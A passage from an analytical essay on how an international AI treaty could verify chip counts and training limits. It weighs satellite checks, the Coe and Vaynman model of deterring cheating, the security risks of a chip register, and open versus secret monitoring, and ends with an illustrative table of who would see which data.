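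Scheduled satellite observations would reveal less at a data center because the chips are indoors, but they could still help confirm a shutdown. Inspectors could name a hall that was supposed to be off and use a thermal satellite to check whether its roof and cooling equipment were cold. An operator could also lay out scrapped servers in a yard for satellites to photograph, much as the United States did with cut-up bombers in the early 1990s. But a server would cover only a few pixels in an image with 30-centimeter resolution, so the image could show how many cases there were but not whether the chips were still inside.

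### When checking a state endangers it

Inspectors who enter a building can learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms. Many scholars blame the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove that fear by admitting enough inspectors, so the real question is why states refuse them. (Coe and Vaynman call a deal "open" if the state cooperates with monitoring at all, whoever sees the results.)

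In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements. The first is that monitoring must make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a state that cheats pays a cost *k* in each period and has a chance *λ* of successfully building the forbidden weapon. If it fails, the other side has a chance *τ* of detecting the attempt. *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race, and *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than after being caught. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if:

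[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose when the deal collapses, either because the new weapon becomes obvious or because inspectors detect the attempt. The right side is what it can expect to gain. With illustrative values of *k* = 1, *λ* = 10 percent, *S* = 10 and *G* = 50, inspectors need at least a 33 percent chance of detecting an attempt in each period. If *G* doubles to 100, they need at least an 89 percent chance. A government that thinks a lead in AI would be decisive should therefore demand much closer monitoring than one that thinks it would only be useful.

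The second requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. Suppose inspections reveal that much once they have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation. In the first example, the two sides can then agree on any chance of detection between 33 and 50 percent, but in the second, no level meets both requirements.

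Iraq is the clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programs also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

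Britain had similar worries between the world wars. It opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would expose its low stocks of war material, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit large warships, because spies could count them in the shipyards without inspections.

Better equipment can ease the conflict between the two requirements. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept the same inspections at home. For the INF Treaty it instead proposed the scanner at Votkinsk, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Oxford scheme applies the same idea to AI training.

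Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. But it is hard to know how often fear of spying was the real obstacle to agreement, since a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can also cite that fear. Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their generals resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) also argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible.

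The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a few would make little difference, but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because honest states might be punished. Sensors monitoring AI chips could produce thousands of false alarms a day, so the problem matters more for an AI treaty than for one on warships. Another difficulty is that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology, as Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023).

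### A chip register in the wrong hands

A register of chip locations could help thieves, but notice of a delivery would be more useful to them than the address of a guarded data center. The MIRI draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of each transfer and has officials agree on the route, so a leak could tell thieves when and where to intercept a shipment. A thousand GB300 chips could travel on one or two trucks and, at the price Megaspeed paid, are worth about $45 million.

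The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that receive the file. If each government had a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year would be about 4 percent with two governments and about 50 percent with 34, the number in the Open Skies Treaty in 2019.

Many of the largest data centers are already in Epoch AI's public catalogue, so an attacker would gain less from their addresses. The register would reveal the most new information about small and military sites that satellites miss. A rival would also most want to check those sites, so Coe and Vaynman's problem is most severe there.

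The MIRI draft makes the problem worse by moving chips into fewer buildings and by allowing sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. A state that filed its register would give a list of targets to the governments most likely to attack them. Small countries would be especially exposed, because a country with three data centers could lose all its computing capacity in three strikes. Weisiger makes a similar point about small nuclear forces in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*.

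The danger may be smaller for chips than for nuclear forces. A surprise attack that destroyed a country's missiles could leave it unable to retaliate, whereas a country that lost its data centers would still have its army and any nuclear weapons. An attacker would therefore have more reason to fear retaliation.

Hashes could limit what each side learns. A government could hand over a hash of every register entry, adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing so that nobody could guess its contents. It would then reveal only the entries that inspectors drew at random. This would hide most serial numbers but not large sites. If one building held a tenth of a country's chips, 30 random draws would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one chip from that building. A site with a thousandth of the chips would have a 97 percent chance of not being drawn. That would protect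 a small military site but also make it very hard to inspect.

### Openness against secrecy

The best evidence for open monitoring is how often outsiders have found things that officials missed or kept to themselves. In 2021, several teams of independent analysts revealed hundreds of new missile silos in northern China within two months. Morić and Korda think the US government probably already knew about many of them. Journalists used customs records to discover that Nvidia had undercounted Megaspeed's chips by 50,000.

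Outsiders make mistakes, as Epoch AI did with the data center in Wisconsin. Supporters of secrecy can argue that if a mistake like that led to a public accusation, a government might have to open a sensitive building to clear its name. But officials working in secret also make mistakes, and fewer people can correct them. According to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing forbidden weapons.

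Open monitoring also gives accusations more weight, because evidence that anyone can examine is even harder to dismiss as political than the findings of the neutral inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. But publishing evidence may reveal how a government obtained it, which would help the next cheater. Satellite appointments partly solve this problem, since the accused state already knows that someone is taking the picture.

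An inspectorate might also withhold a finding because a powerful member objects or because its director fears that the treaty will collapse. Under Open Skies, no office can withhold the photographs, since any member can request them. A closed system needs some other protection, such as a deadline for the inspectorate to report its findings to every member.

Secrecy probably leads governments to declare more. Suppose a state with a million chips would declare 900,000 if the list were public, but 980,000 if only an inspectorate saw it. The public list would leave 100,000 chips undeclared and the private one 20,000. The public list would leave fewer chips unaccounted for only if outsiders found more than 80,000 of those 100,000. They might if the chips were all in one large building, but probably not if the state had spread them among small sites.

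The two sides disagree least about model weights and trade secrets. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would spread what the treaty is meant to control, and companies would resist monitoring that gave their code to competitors. Supporters of openness can still ask for safety test results and a description of the methods used. Even these need some editing, because a detailed report on how a model helped with a weapon could serve as instructions.

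Private talks also make it easier to settle a dispute. A government that has miscounted its chips can correct the number quietly, whereas a public correction may look like a confession. New START had a joint commission for such questions. But a cheater could keep talking until a forbidden training run is finished, so a treaty could allow only a few days of private discussion if inspectors suspected that one was under way.

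### An illustrative design

No government has proposed the following design. It is an illustration of how an AI treaty could choose a different audience for each item.

| Item | Who sees it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip totals for each country | The public, twice a year | Outsiders can compare them with sales records |
| Coordinates of large civilian sites | All treaty parties | Satellites can find most of them anyway |
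| Coordinates of small and military sites | The inspectorate; the rival's inspectors only when they visit | A full list would help an attacker |
| Serial numbers | The inspectorate | Smugglers could copy them onto fake servers |
| Model test results | Full results to the inspectorate, a short verdict to all parties | Details could help someone misuse the model |
| Inspection findings | The inspected state at once, all parties after 14 days, the public after 60 | The state can correct errors, but nobody can bury the finding |

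Chip totals are the easiest item to publish because they reveal little about any one site. Serial numbers need more protection because of schemes like the one alleged in the Super Micro case. The inspectorate could still let a buyer enter a single serial number and learn whether the owner had reported that chip missing. This would make stolen chips harder to sell while keeping the full list private.

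The short verdict on a model would record which tests it took, whether it passed and which limits apply to it. Other governments would need this to decide whether to allow the model on their territory. Nobody would receive the weights, and any checks on them would run inside sealed equipment that reported only the result.

Inspectors who find signs of a forbidden training run in progress should have to tell all parties within 24 hours instead of waiting 14 days, since 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in three days. The release of findings should also be automatic in every case. Under New START, either government could block publication of private details by withholding its agreement, and a similar rule here would let a violator keep a finding secret.

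Spying would be the main threat to this design. The inspectorate would hold the coordinates of every military site, and what happened to the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust it with that information. Using inspectors from both rival states would help each side guard against bias, but it would also bring each side's officials close to the other's files. The inspectorate could encrypt each country's list and require a key from that country to open an entry. A country that withheld its key would be refusing an inspection, and all parties would learn of the refusal within a day.

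Governments could also learn secrets by combining the data they are allowed to see. Suppose a country publishes a total of one million H100-equivalents and every party knows that its large civilian sites hold 900,000. The other parties can work out that the remaining 100,000 are in small or military sites. Rounding the total to the nearest half million would hide this number, but it could also hide that 100,000 chips had been diverted. A country that joined would therefore have to reveal to its rivals roughly how many chips it kept at small and military sites, even if it kept the sites' locations secret.
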